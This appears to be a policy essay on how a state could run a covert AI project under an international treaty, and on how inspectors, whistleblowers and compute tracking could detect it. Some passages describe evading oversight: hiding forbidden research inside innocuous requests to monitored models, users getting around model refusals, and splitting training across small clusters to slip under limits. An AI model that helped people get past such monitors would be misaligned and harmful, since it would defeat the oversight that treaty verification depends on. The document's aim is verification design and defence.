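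In a discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders writes that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, and about a tenth of its research and development spending in 2024 went to final training runs, so a year's final runs use roughly 5 percent of its compute for that year. This suggests that the AI Futures Project's covert project would need about a year and a half to repeat a leading company's final runs from one year. By the rule above, research would save it time if its algorithms improved at least twofold a year. The calculation mixes two years' data from one company, but it does not depend on how large frontier runs have become by 2029.

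### Whether scattered chips can train together

The times in the stock table assume that all the hidden chips can share one training run, which may be false if the state has spread them over many buildings. Suppose it can link only 10,000 chips, about as many as the largest site that satellites might miss would hold. The direct run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would then take 3.2 years, however many chips were hidden elsewhere.

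Research can use all the chips anyway, because agents and small tests do not need fast links between sites. If L is the number of chips that can train together, the research route takes R/S years of research and then T/(gL) years of training, while the direct route takes T/L. Research first is therefore quicker if

R < (S/L) × T(1 − 1/g)

This is the original break-even limit multiplied by S/L. A state with 500,000 chips that can link only 10,000 could use up to 1.4 million chip-years on research, nearly three times OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, and still finish sooner than with a direct run. If it spent a year on research and found a tenfold gain, it could do the final run in 116 days and finish after about 16 months instead of 38. For a state with many scattered chips, research can be the better choice even when it uses far more total compute.

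Much therefore depends on progress in distributed training. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, reported that Google DeepMind had developed a method that cuts the bandwidth needed between sites by a factor of about 100. If it works at full scale, a state could train on many small clusters as though they were one large cluster. About 23 sites of 5,000 chips each would supply enough compute for the Grok 4 run in 100 days. That prospect is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres.

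In practice, the largest successful decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. With Grok 4 as the frontier, that would be 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 32 chip-years. Even after a tenfold efficiency gain, the covert project's final run would be about 100 times as large as that. The record probably understates what a determined state could do, because companies that can build a single huge site have little reason to split their biggest runs among distant ones. Progress in distributed training would make direct runs easier to hide and give states with large scattered stocks of chips less reason to do research first.

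### The two routes side by side

The table compares the two routes for the smaller target, with a tenfold gain and 20,000 chip-years of research.

| | Direct run | Research first |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 31,700 chip-years | 23,200 chip-years |
| Peak chips in one place, for a 100-day run | 116,000 | 11,600 |
| Power for those chips | About 130 MW | About 13 MW |
| Fast links | Between all chips for the whole run | For the final run and the largest tests |
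| Duration on 20,000 chips | 19 months | About 14 months |
| Duration on 500,000 linked chips | 23 days | Probably months, since tests depend on earlier results |
| Skilled staff | Engineers who can keep a huge cluster working | Researchers who can choose and judge ideas, and a smaller engineering team |
| Certainty of result | Fairly high at a known scale, lower beyond it | Low until the project has found and confirmed the gain |

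The final cluster in the research route would still draw more than 10 megawatts, so satellites might find it. If the run took six months instead of 100 days, it would need about 6,300 chips and 7 megawatts.

The direct run could also fail. Berg and Ho point out that a large jump in scale usually requires smaller trial runs first, to check whether the training recipe still works, and that GPT-4.5 took longer and much more human effort than expected. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that such experiments are essential before an expensive pretraining run. A state repeating a run that its own companies had already done could skip many of these experiments, but a state attempting a run ten times beyond the frontier would need them, so its direct run would also involve some research.

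The risk of failure can be put into the break-even condition. Suppose the research succeeds with probability q, and the state falls back on the direct run if it fails. On average, the research route is then cheaper only if

R < q × T(1 − 1/g)

With 20,000 chip-years of research and a tenfold gain, the state would have to be at least 70 percent confident of success. With 5,000 chip-years, 18 percent would be enough. A state with too few chips for the direct run might accept much worse odds, because without the research it would have no chance of success.

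### Which inputs change the ranking

The next table compares the two routes' total compute, changing one input at a time. Unless a row lists a different value, the direct run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the research takes 20,000 chip-years, and the gain in training efficiency is tenfold. With these values, the research route takes 23,200 chip-years and the direct run 31,700.

| Input | Pessimistic for research | Optimistic for research |
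|---|---|---|
| Run avoided | 10^26 FLOP: 20,600 against 6,300, direct run cheaper | 5 × 10^27 FLOP: 51,700 against 317,000, research cheaper |
| Efficiency gain | 2 times: 35,800 against 31,700, direct run cheaper | 100 times: 20,300 against 31,700, research cheaper |
| Cost of the research | 500,000 chip-years: 503,000 against 31,700, direct run cheaper | 5,000 chip-years: 8,200 against 31,700, research cheaper |
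| Chance that research succeeds | 50 percent: 37,400 on average against 31,700, direct run cheaper | 90 percent: 26,000 on average against 31,700, research cheaper |

Two other inputs affect how long each route takes more than how much compute it needs. The first is the size of the chip stock. With 1.5 million linked chips, the direct run takes eight days and doing research first is pointless, but with 20,000 chips, research first saves about five months. The second is how many of its chips a state can link. If it can link all of a 500,000-chip stock, the direct run finishes much sooner, but if it can link only 10,000 of them, the research route finishes almost two years sooner.

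Changing any one of these inputs can reverse the ranking, so we can't say in general that secret research takes less compute than a secret pretraining run. The compute needed for research has by far the widest range, with a high estimate 100 times the low one, and neither is absurd. The high estimate assumes that a covert project would need to use compute as OpenAI does, and the low one assumes that unpublished experiments use about 50 times as much compute as published ones. A project would be near the low end if its agents were good enough to choose promising ideas, and closer to the high end if it had to test everything.

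The pessimistic value for the efficiency gain, a factor of two, would be a disappointing result for a year's work by today's standards. The optimistic value could be too low. A commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* worries that a secret project might build something like a human brain. The commenter estimates that the brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as one H100. At that rate, 25 years of experience takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/600 of the compute used for the Grok 4 run. This leaves out everything that evolution built into the brain before birth, and nobody knows how to write the algorithm. One reply to a similar worry under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* was that large, sudden architectural advances that work with little compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

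The compute needed for a secret frontier pretraining run will probably keep rising, which favours the research route. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year, while the world's stock of chips has grown roughly threefold, so a state that hides a constant share of the world's chips needs longer each year to match the frontier directly. If a treaty came into force in 2026 and stopped the growth of frontier runs, states with several hundred thousand linked chips could match the frontier without first improving their algorithms. If it came into force two or three years later, more of those states would need better algorithms first.

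All the figures assume that chips run at half their peak speed. At a quarter of peak speed, the middle of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, the direct run would take 63,400 chip-years instead of 31,700. The experiments and the final run would also take twice as much chip time, so the comparison would change only if experiments used chips less efficiently than a well-run training job. Denain and Wu think they do. If experiments were half as efficient as the final run, the research would take twice the chip time, or about 40,000 chip-years in the illustration, which is more than the 31,700 for the whole direct run.

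## How long a secret project would take: the AI Futures Project's model

How long a secret project would take depends on the number of hidden chips, the ability of the AI agents, the speed of their research and the chance of detection. The most detailed public forecast is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project scenario that is also the source of the earlier estimate of diverted chips. The group estimates that a secret project would have about a 10 percent chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected. This estimate applies only under the deal described in the scenario.

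### The deal

The announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive government action, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the plan for business readers and reports that its authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Thomas Larsen was the lead author, and Brendan Halstead led the modelling of covert projects.

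The United States proposes the deal in 2029. Large buyers and sellers of chips declare their transactions, starting with companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Within a year, the two sides have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, and each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The 2,800 threshold is far looser than the 16 chips in MIRI's draft, but that many chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 100 days only if efficiency improved about 40-fold.

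During the first year, companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Each side installs devices at the data centres to confirm that the other is not training. Training resumes in 2030 under an international body called the Consortium. Companies publish nearly all their research but keep their models' weights private. Models improve until 2035, when they match top human experts in every field. The Consortium then holds them at that level for about five years while researchers work on making more powerful AI safe.

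### What the estimate combines

The group gives two sizes for the hidden stock, 1.5 million H100-equivalents as its median and about 500,000 in one branch of the scenario. The smaller figure seems to fit better with the claim that the project would have a thirtieth of the leading laboratories' earlier compute. Thirty times 500,000 is 15 million, or 7.5 percent of the scenario's 200 million chips, which is close to the 9 percent that OpenAI held at the end of 2025, whereas thirty times 1.5 million is 45 million, or more than 22 percent.

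The project would start with a copy of the best model its country has when the deal begins, about a year before AI can automate coding. Getting a better one later would be harder. As Scott Alexander describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten, legal data centres would have links to the outside so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. The team also thinks the project would find it very hard to use legal models for secret research, because monitors would watch what people ask the models to do.

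To turn chips and algorithms into progress, forecasters often combine them into one quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents the group's earlier forecasting model, traces the history of this idea. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain, then counted better algorithms as extra training compute. Later models by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. A covert project's training compute hardly changes once the deal begins, so nearly all its progress must come from better algorithms, which it can find itself or learn from the research that legal laboratories publish.

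The 10 percent estimate also allows for detection, so it is the chance that the project is fast enough multiplied by the chance that nobody finds it in time. For illustration, it could combine a 30 percent chance of staying hidden with about a one in three chance of being fast enough, or an 80 percent chance of staying hidden with a one in eight chance of being fast enough. The first combination would be much more worrying if the treaty's inspectors turned out to be less effective than the group expects.

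### More than a decade

The group forecasts slower progress for a covert project than for an unrestricted race. Hamamoto gives the dates in the scenario's race branch, where American companies automate AI research and nobody stops them. The last column shows how fast AI software research would be compared with today.

| Milestone | Date in the race | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | Early 2030 | 5 times |
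| AI surpasses human AI researchers | Mid-2030 | 25 times |
| AI outperforms top experts in every field | Late 2030 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | Early 2031 | 10,000 times |

A reader who worked through the branch about a Chinese covert project concluded that the project's AI would outperform top experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why the project needed more than ten years to do what the leading companies would have done in one. The AI Futures Project did not dispute the dates. It replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has about 500,000 chips in a world with 200 million.

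The answer is plausible, but it doesn't determine how long the delay should be. From early 2029, the race branch takes a little under two years to produce AI that outperforms top experts, and the covert branch takes about 14. If research slowed in exact proportion to compute, having a thirtieth of the compute would stretch those two years to more than 50. The covert project is only about eight times slower than the race. Either its researchers get more out of each chip, or they benefit from published research, or both.

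Training a large model accounts for little of the 14 years. By the arithmetic above, 500,000 linked chips could match a 2028 frontier training run in about two and a half years, and the project can copy an existing model anyway. Most of the time must go to research beyond what anyone knew when the deal began, and the project can run few experiments.

Alexander reports a similar figure. He writes that, by the group's calculation, a state that hid 1.5 percent of compute and trained the most dangerous military AI it could would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He treats this as a deadline. If the parties expect the hidden project to succeed eventually, they have to get what they want from the deal before then, which is one reason the plan does not pause AI for longer.

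In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a more concrete example, a hypothetical covert project with 100,000 chips in a world that had stopped AI development. By 2040, the project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient than in 2030 and be a few years from fully automating AI research. That is a gain of 26 to 58 percent a year, far below the whole field's historical rate of threefold a year. At the slower pace, making up a thirtyfold shortage of compute would take 7 to 15 years. The example involved fewer chips than the group's main estimates, but it is consistent with a project taking about a decade.

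The project's chips could also wear out. A commenter in the same discussion believed that most chips break after about five years of use, and did not remember the group's supplement on covert projects accounting for this. If that lifetime is right, a project that started in 2029 would lose most of its chips by the mid-2030s and would have to smuggle replacements out of a supply chain that inspectors were watching. Losing chips would delay the project further, so if the 10 percent estimate leaves out wear, it would be too high.

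The AI Futures Project's members had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They say they are still substantially uncertain and that further work could significantly improve the analysis. The 10 percent is their best guess, and it assumes that the United States competently carries out one particular set of policies. They also put the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly weaker by 2040 at about 50 percent, so they consider this outcome much more likely than a successful secret project.

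### Why the starting date matters

The team thinks covert projects are much more worrying if the deal comes after AI has automated coding. One team member said that starting the deal a year before that point, as in the scenario, looks "very good", and that starting it earlier looks even better.

The dates in the two branches suggest that almost all of the delay comes early, while the project's agents are still weak researchers and every improvement depends on a small number of experiments. Even on hidden chips, the project takes only about a year to get from AI that outperforms top experts to superintelligence. If the state already had an automated coder when the deal began, it would skip part of the slow early period, because its few chips would be running better researchers from the start.

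The same team member expects a deal to become more feasible later, because AI will have affected the world more and governments will be more willing to take drastic steps. But the events that persuade governments to act could also give a covert project a dangerous starting point.

AI may also be further along by the time of a 2029 deal than the scenario assumes. According to Hamamoto, Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he saw about a 50 percent chance of the whole AI research process being automated by the end of 2028. On that forecast, the scenario's deal has about an even chance of coming after the point where its authors become much more worried. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led a quarter of its AI research and development by August 2026 is weaker evidence in the same direction, since people still supervised that work.

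### More chips, fewer new algorithms

Under the plan, legal AI improves mainly because companies train it with more compute. The Consortium deliberately slows work on algorithms, although a treaty that limits AI would normally limit chips. The group chose this approach because algorithms spread to covert projects and chips do not. A government also cannot recall an algorithm once other people have learned it, whereas it can switch off a data centre.

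Hamamoto reports that the world's stock in the scenario reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034, about 300 times the stock at the start of 2029. If legal models improve only because of that growth, a project with 1.5 million hidden chips gains nothing from it, and its share of the world's compute falls from 0.75 percent to 0.0025 percent. If legal laboratories instead make the same progress with algorithms that are 300 times more efficient, and publish them, the hidden chips could train as good a model as 450 million chips could have at the start of 2029, more than twice the world's stock at that time.

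How well this works depends on how much the Consortium can slow algorithmic progress. The next table shows how long published improvements would take to make up for a thirtyfold shortage of training compute if the covert project did no research of its own and could use everything it read.

| Speed of published algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Years to offset a thirtyfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
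| Historical rate | 3 times | 3 |
| Half as fast | 1.7 times | 6 |
| A quarter as fast | 1.3 times | 12 |
| A tenth as fast | 1.1 times | 31 |

By the end of that time, the hidden chips could train a model about as capable as the leading laboratories could have trained just before the deal. The project would still need more progress to match top human experts, and it would have fewer chips for experiments than those laboratories had. The table is also somewhat pessimistic because some progress is hard to copy. The group's examples are large collections of training tasks, software designed together with particular chips, and algorithms that work well only in large runs.

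One critic doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He described a company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset, and competitors copying the method while an understaffed regulator argues with other countries over whether to ban it. At half the historical rate, published research would make up for the thirtyfold shortage by about 2035. A covert project could then enter the last, fast stretch of research several years earlier than in the group's covert branch. The critic preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain, since physical equipment is easier to control.

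The plan's openness makes leaks easier, since a covert project can read what legal laboratories publish. The group expects openness to also leave less research worth reading, because companies gain less from funding discoveries they have to publish. But readers pointed out that a company could still profit from being first, and that researchers like to publish. One of them reported that Romeo Dean, an author of the plan, had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

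The alternative is to restrict chips and let algorithms improve. One contributor to the AI Futures Project thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The group considers a version of it competitive with its own plan and acknowledges that it would be easier to enforce. Its disadvantage, listed in the table, is that every published discovery would make a covert project's chips more useful. The covert project would also face less competition from legal AI. The group thinks 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage in a world full of legal AI, but might give a lot after a shutdown.

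The critic who wanted to dismantle the supply chain drew the opposite conclusion. A state with a secret superior AI could do more harm in a world with billions of legal chips, robots and drones, because it could put its model in control of them. Without that equipment, it would have to build its own factories and weapons, and other countries would probably notice. Both points hold, but at different stages, because abundant legal compute makes a modest secret lead less useful and a large one more dangerous.

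### Algorithms that would break the forecast

A much more efficient architecture could make the chip shortage almost irrelevant. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, has argued that the path to human-level AI depends on researchers experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He expects that once they discover the right approach, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train superintelligence from scratch. If he is right, a covert project would not need to match the leading laboratories' research budgets, and the delay predicted by a forecast based mainly on compute would be far too long.

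The team notes that such advances have been rare and sees nothing in the plan that obviously makes them more likely, though it acknowledges that progress in neuroscience could help. This is a reasonable forecast for one project over a few years. But over more than a decade, with capable AI helping neuroscientists and other researchers, the past rate is a less reliable guide.

Some readers want governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish, much as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. The AI Futures Project replied that this would have benefits, but that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. Another participant argued that if only American and Chinese officials could see an extremely efficient algorithm, their governments would be best able to run it in secret. The restriction would keep the algorithm from smaller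 groups, but those two governments are also the most likely to violate the treaty.

A covert project could also rediscover methods that the Consortium had banned. A reader asked what would prevent this, and the group's general answer is that the project would lack compute. But a shortage of compute would be less of an obstacle to rediscovering a banned method than to finding one that laboratories had never looked for. The project would already know that the banned method works, and sometimes roughly what it is, so its agents could skip most of the failed ideas that came before it.

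A secret project could also speed up its work by using legally operated AI systems. By the mid-2030s, millions of these would be as good as top human experts, and the project lacks researchers of that quality. A commenter pointed out that the group acknowledges, in its plan's supplement on transparency, that someone could hide research inside apparently harmless requests to monitored models. The defence also relies partly on training models to refuse, and users have repeatedly found ways around refusals. The commenter noted that the group gives precise targets for verifying compute but none for how much hidden research could get past the monitors. Even limited help would matter, because the project's best agents would otherwise date from before the deal.

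### What happens to legal compute if the deal fails

Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", a huge number of chips that companies would not be allowed to use for the most dangerous research but could quickly turn to it if the deal collapsed. The 60 billion H100-equivalents of 2034 would be 40,000 times the median hidden stock, so even a small part of them would do more research than any covert project could. The objection is serious because the group itself estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or weakens.

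The group proposes a way to make a country that abandons the deal lose its compute. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, putting each country's chips within reach of the other's armed forces. If the deal broke down, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to prevent their capture. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

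This threat might deter an open break but, as one commenter argued, it would not deter steady, deniable cheating. It could also make a hidden stock more useful. A million and a half chips are negligible beside 60 billion, but if both sides destroyed most of their declared chips, the hidden ones could be a large share of those left. Their owner would also have every algorithm that the legal laboratories had published.

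## How a secret research project could be found, and what gap in the count is tolerable

Uncounted chips are dangerous only if a state can use them long enough for a secret project to succeed. A treaty can tolerate some if inspectors would find the project and other governments would stop it before then. Secret research is harder to notice than a secret frontier pretraining run because it needs fewer people and doesn't need a giant site until the end. But it takes months or years, and the longer it runs, the more likely someone is to discover it.

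### What a research project gives away

A secret research project can keep its chips in buildings too small for satellites to pick out, and its AI agents send only text between sites. At first the project may do nothing that looks unusual, because the state can copy a model it already has.

A secret project could also be detected in other ways. Supply chain records may show that some chips are missing. Spreading 20,000 chips around a country hides them from any one utility, but together they still draw about 20 megawatts. The project also needs engineers who can keep clusters running and scientists who can judge results, and few people can do either. It is most visible when it gathers its chips for the final training run, which is also when other governments have the least time left to react.

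The closest published analysis concerns a state that trains one large model on many small sets of chips linked over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found a loophole in MIRI's own draft treaty, whose 16-chip limit counted only computing speed. A state could collect thousands of chips in sets below the limit and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI now proposes that the treaty also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sets.

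The memory limit also makes it harder to run agents. The H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that runs models unusually well, has 96 gigabytes of memory. About 107 H20s match the computing speed of 16 H100s, but only 13 fit under the memory limit.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. That argument is weaker against a research project. With 20,000 chips, the project would need only about 1,250 sets of 16, and a technician who visited one would see chips running an ordinary model.

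### People who could talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips, attached devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and attached devices that measure things such as power use. The three human methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but that the technical methods still need substantial research. They rate the effectiveness of all three human methods as unclear.

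Scher and colleagues propose protecting anyone who reports concealed chips, undeclared data centres or prohibited research in good faith. Non-disclosure agreements would be void in such cases, and treaty members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers could expose any part of a covert project, including parts that no sensor covers. But they must be able to get a message out, which is hardest in the states most able to keep a project secret.

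How well this works depends on how many people know. If each of n people has a chance p of reporting the project in any year, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it for t years is

(1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose each person on the project has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 5,000 people, which is Scher and colleagues' rough estimate of the technical staff at the top AI companies, someone would almost certainly report it within a year. With 500 people, the chance falls to 39 percent, and with 50 it falls to 5 percent. Nobody knows the real probability per person, and a state would choose loyal staff, so these figures only illustrate how much secrecy a state gains by having AI agents do work that people used to do.

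Some evidence suggests that AI researchers worry about where their work is leading. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. But signing a public letter is much safer than exposing a government's secret programme, and a government would be unlikely to hire people who had signed to work on such a programme.

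Interviews could reveal a project even if nobody volunteered information. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields. Inspectors would track where these people work and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from forbidden research. A group of well-known specialists who stopped publishing and took vaguely described jobs would attract attention, as would colleagues whose accounts of the same job did not match.

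The number of people to watch is manageable if only the most important researchers matter. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge budget to develop a frontier model. AI agents weaken this approach, because a state might use many of them to replace a few missing experts. A treaty could also give specialists a reason to stay visible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research, partly so that they would not sell their knowledge.

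Interviewees may lie. The draft also allows officials from an interviewee's own country to sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct, and a scientist is unlikely to reveal a state secret in front of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it.

### Intelligence and inspections

Intelligence agencies can investigate a suspected state without its permission by recruiting people, breaking into computer networks and intercepting communications. They might find a project's budget or its source of chips without locating a data centre. IFP recommends that American agencies collect more information on foreign AI development and build their own means of monitoring computing abroad. Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*) think such methods can show broadly what another state is doing, but cannot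 reliably show what its chips are computing.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that people with direct access to secrets will become more valuable as AI makes technical collection cheap and fills the information environment with noise and disinformation. It also notes that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources. Recruiting someone inside a covert project may therefore become both more useful and more dangerous, and a heavily automated project would have fewer people to recruit.

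When intelligence points to a particular building, a challenge inspection could show whether it houses a secret project. Under the draft, the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A project that kept 20,000 chips in groups of 96 would have about 210 sites, so inspectors could visit fewer than a tenth of them in a year even if they knew every address. However, MIRI suggests that network evidence at one site could reveal the others.

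The voting rule is a weakness because challenge inspections would need the consensus of the Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would still be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The other side would then have to act without physical proof, which might take longer and win less support from its allies.

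### Legal AI used for forbidden research

A state could also use declared data centres to help its covert project. For these sites, the draft proposes cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and declarations of what the chips are doing. Inspectors could check the declarations by rerunning some of the work. Cameras and resident inspectors are already used at nuclear facilities. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals there, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

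These measures are better at catching secret training than secret research by agents. Slow links between chips can largely restrict a data centre to running models rather than training them. That would stop a state from using declared chips for large experiments, but not from using agents to propose ideas, write code or analyse results. As estimated earlier, the agents for a project with 500 human researchers would need a few hundred to a few thousand chips. Hiding that much work among the millions of chips that serve ordinary users might be easier than hiding that many chips.

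Detecting secret AI research requires someone to judge what the models are being asked to do. Scher and colleagues think this is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model, and that it may become impossible if AI keeps improving before a treaty starts. AI companies already look for requests about biological weapons, but nobody outside the companies knows how many they miss. A request to fix a program that trains a neural network could come from a covert project or from a company building a permitted medical model. Inspectors would therefore need to look for patterns across many requests, and the AI companies' customers would not want foreign officials reading their requests.

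To protect that privacy, Harack and colleagues propose putting verification hardware in each declared data centre and having a separate centre, checked by both sides, analyse the evidence without exposing it. They designed the scheme on the pessimistic assumptions that small data centres can train large models together and that algorithms may improve quickly. They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the hardware to cost less than $10 billion initially and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him.

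Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to check. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to them and rely more on automated checks. A state that wanted to run forbidden research would choose a site where inspectors had the least access, so the automated checks there would have to work especially well.

In September 2026 the US government announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents. Axios reported that month that the next exchange was due by November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel lets one country inspect the other's data centres, but IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and agree on guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI ability. Engineers from both countries would have to test the verification equipment together before either government trusted it.

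### Restricting research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues want a treaty to restrict some research directly. The restricted topics would include training methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train models outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. A treaty body would ban some of this work and require governments to monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

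They argue that limits on chips lose their value as algorithms improve. If progress is steady, the parties can see the limits weakening and lower them, but a single large discovery could undermine the treaty without warning. They also worry about approaches to AI that need far less computing than today's. They point out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

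A ban would hinder even a covert project that ignored it. The project would have no stream of published discoveries to copy, and its researchers could not pass off their work as an ordinary job. The draft would also let inspectors check the code used in permitted medium-sized training runs against a list of approved methods. An unknown method in one of those runs would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. The state would therefore have to test its discoveries at scale on hidden chips rather than declared ones.

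The first objection is about free speech. The United States already restricts some knowledge under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which covers information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. A ban on AI research would affect far more people, since the techniques are already widespread and much of the work is published.

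A ban on AI research would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach without anyone knowing. The line between banned and permitted research is unclear too, because a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 transparency plan* considers banning only AI research that needs a lot of computing. Inspectors could enforce that through declarations and visits, without access to anyone's algorithms. But small-scale research would remain legal, and many past discoveries needed very little computing.

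A third objection is that a ban would leave outsiders knowing less about AI. The AI Futures Project's own plan would instead make companies publish their research. The commentary *total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness central to the plan, because governments would base regulation on what they could see. Under a ban, they would have little idea how quickly a covert project might be progressing. International authorities could run a small, closely supervised project with as many chips as they thought a violator might have. That would show them what to expect, but it would require doing the research that the treaty was meant to prevent, and the discoveries could leak.

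I think there is a stronger case for restricting large-scale research than for restricting ideas. Inspectors can count the chips used in large experiments, and stopping those experiments would keep companies from confirming and publishing the discoveries most useful to a violator. A ban on ideas would do more harm to free speech and public knowledge, and the projects most important to stop are small enough to escape it.

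### A tolerance based on time

The aim of nuclear inspectors, to detect a diversion in time, also gives a rule for chips. As before, S is the number of hidden chips, L the number that can train together, R the compute for research, T the compute for a direct run and g the efficiency gain. The project takes

R/S + T/(g × L)

years. Let D be the time inspectors need to have a high chance of finding the project, and A the time governments need to confirm the finding and stop it. The gap in the count is tolerable if the project would take longer than D + A. If the state can link all its chips, the largest tolerable stock is

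(R + T/g) / (D + A)

The response has to be complete before the final training run ends. Afterwards the state could copy the model elsewhere, and seizing the chips would not remove it.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, or about 317,000 chip-years. A secret project uses 20,000 chip-years on research that makes training ten times more efficient, for a total of 51,700 chip-years. The project has 500 staff, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a year, and all other methods together have a 50 percent chance of finding it in a year. It then has about a 30 percent chance of surviving a year undetected, and inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding it within 1.9 years. If governments need another six months to respond, detection and response together (D + A) take about 2.4 years, and the tolerable gap in the count is about 21,000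 H100-equivalents.

| Change to the example | Tolerance (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| No change | 21,000 |
| State trains directly, without research | 130,000 |
| Research costs 5,000 chip-years | 15,000 |
| Research costs 200,000 chip-years | 95,000 |
| Research brings a hundredfold gain | 9,500 |
| Project has 50 staff | 14,000 |
| Governments take 18 months to respond | 15,000 |
| Dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 9,500 |

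In this example, the treaty could tolerate about six times as many missing chips if it had to guard only against direct training and not also against secret research. The 50 percent chance of detection is a guess. A real project would be easier to find during its final run than during its research.

A gap of 21,000 chips is about 0.1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That share is the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for what China could divert. The same gap is about 0.05 percent of the stock in October 2026 and 0.01 percent of the 200 million chips in the group's 2029 scenario, so the inventory would have to be 99.99 percent complete by 2029. If inspectors cannot achieve that, governments would have to shorten D and A instead. A project with 500,000 linked chips could do the direct run in about eight months, so governments would have to detect it and respond within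 that time.

A treaty needs a limit on the largest cluster as well as on the total. If the state could link only 10,000 chips, its final run in the example would take 3.2 years, longer than D + A, however many chips it had elsewhere. But a state with many scattered chips could do more research and so need a smaller final run. With 500,000 hidden chips, a year of research and a hundredfold gain, it could finish that run on 10,000 linked chips in four months.

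### How the result compares with the proposals

The 16-chip limit in the draft treaty is a limit of the second kind. It caps the size of each unregistered cluster but not the number of clusters, and about 1,300 clusters of 16 chips would reach the tolerance in the example. Its main use is legal, because any larger unregistered cluster is itself a violation and inspectors do not have to prove what it was for.

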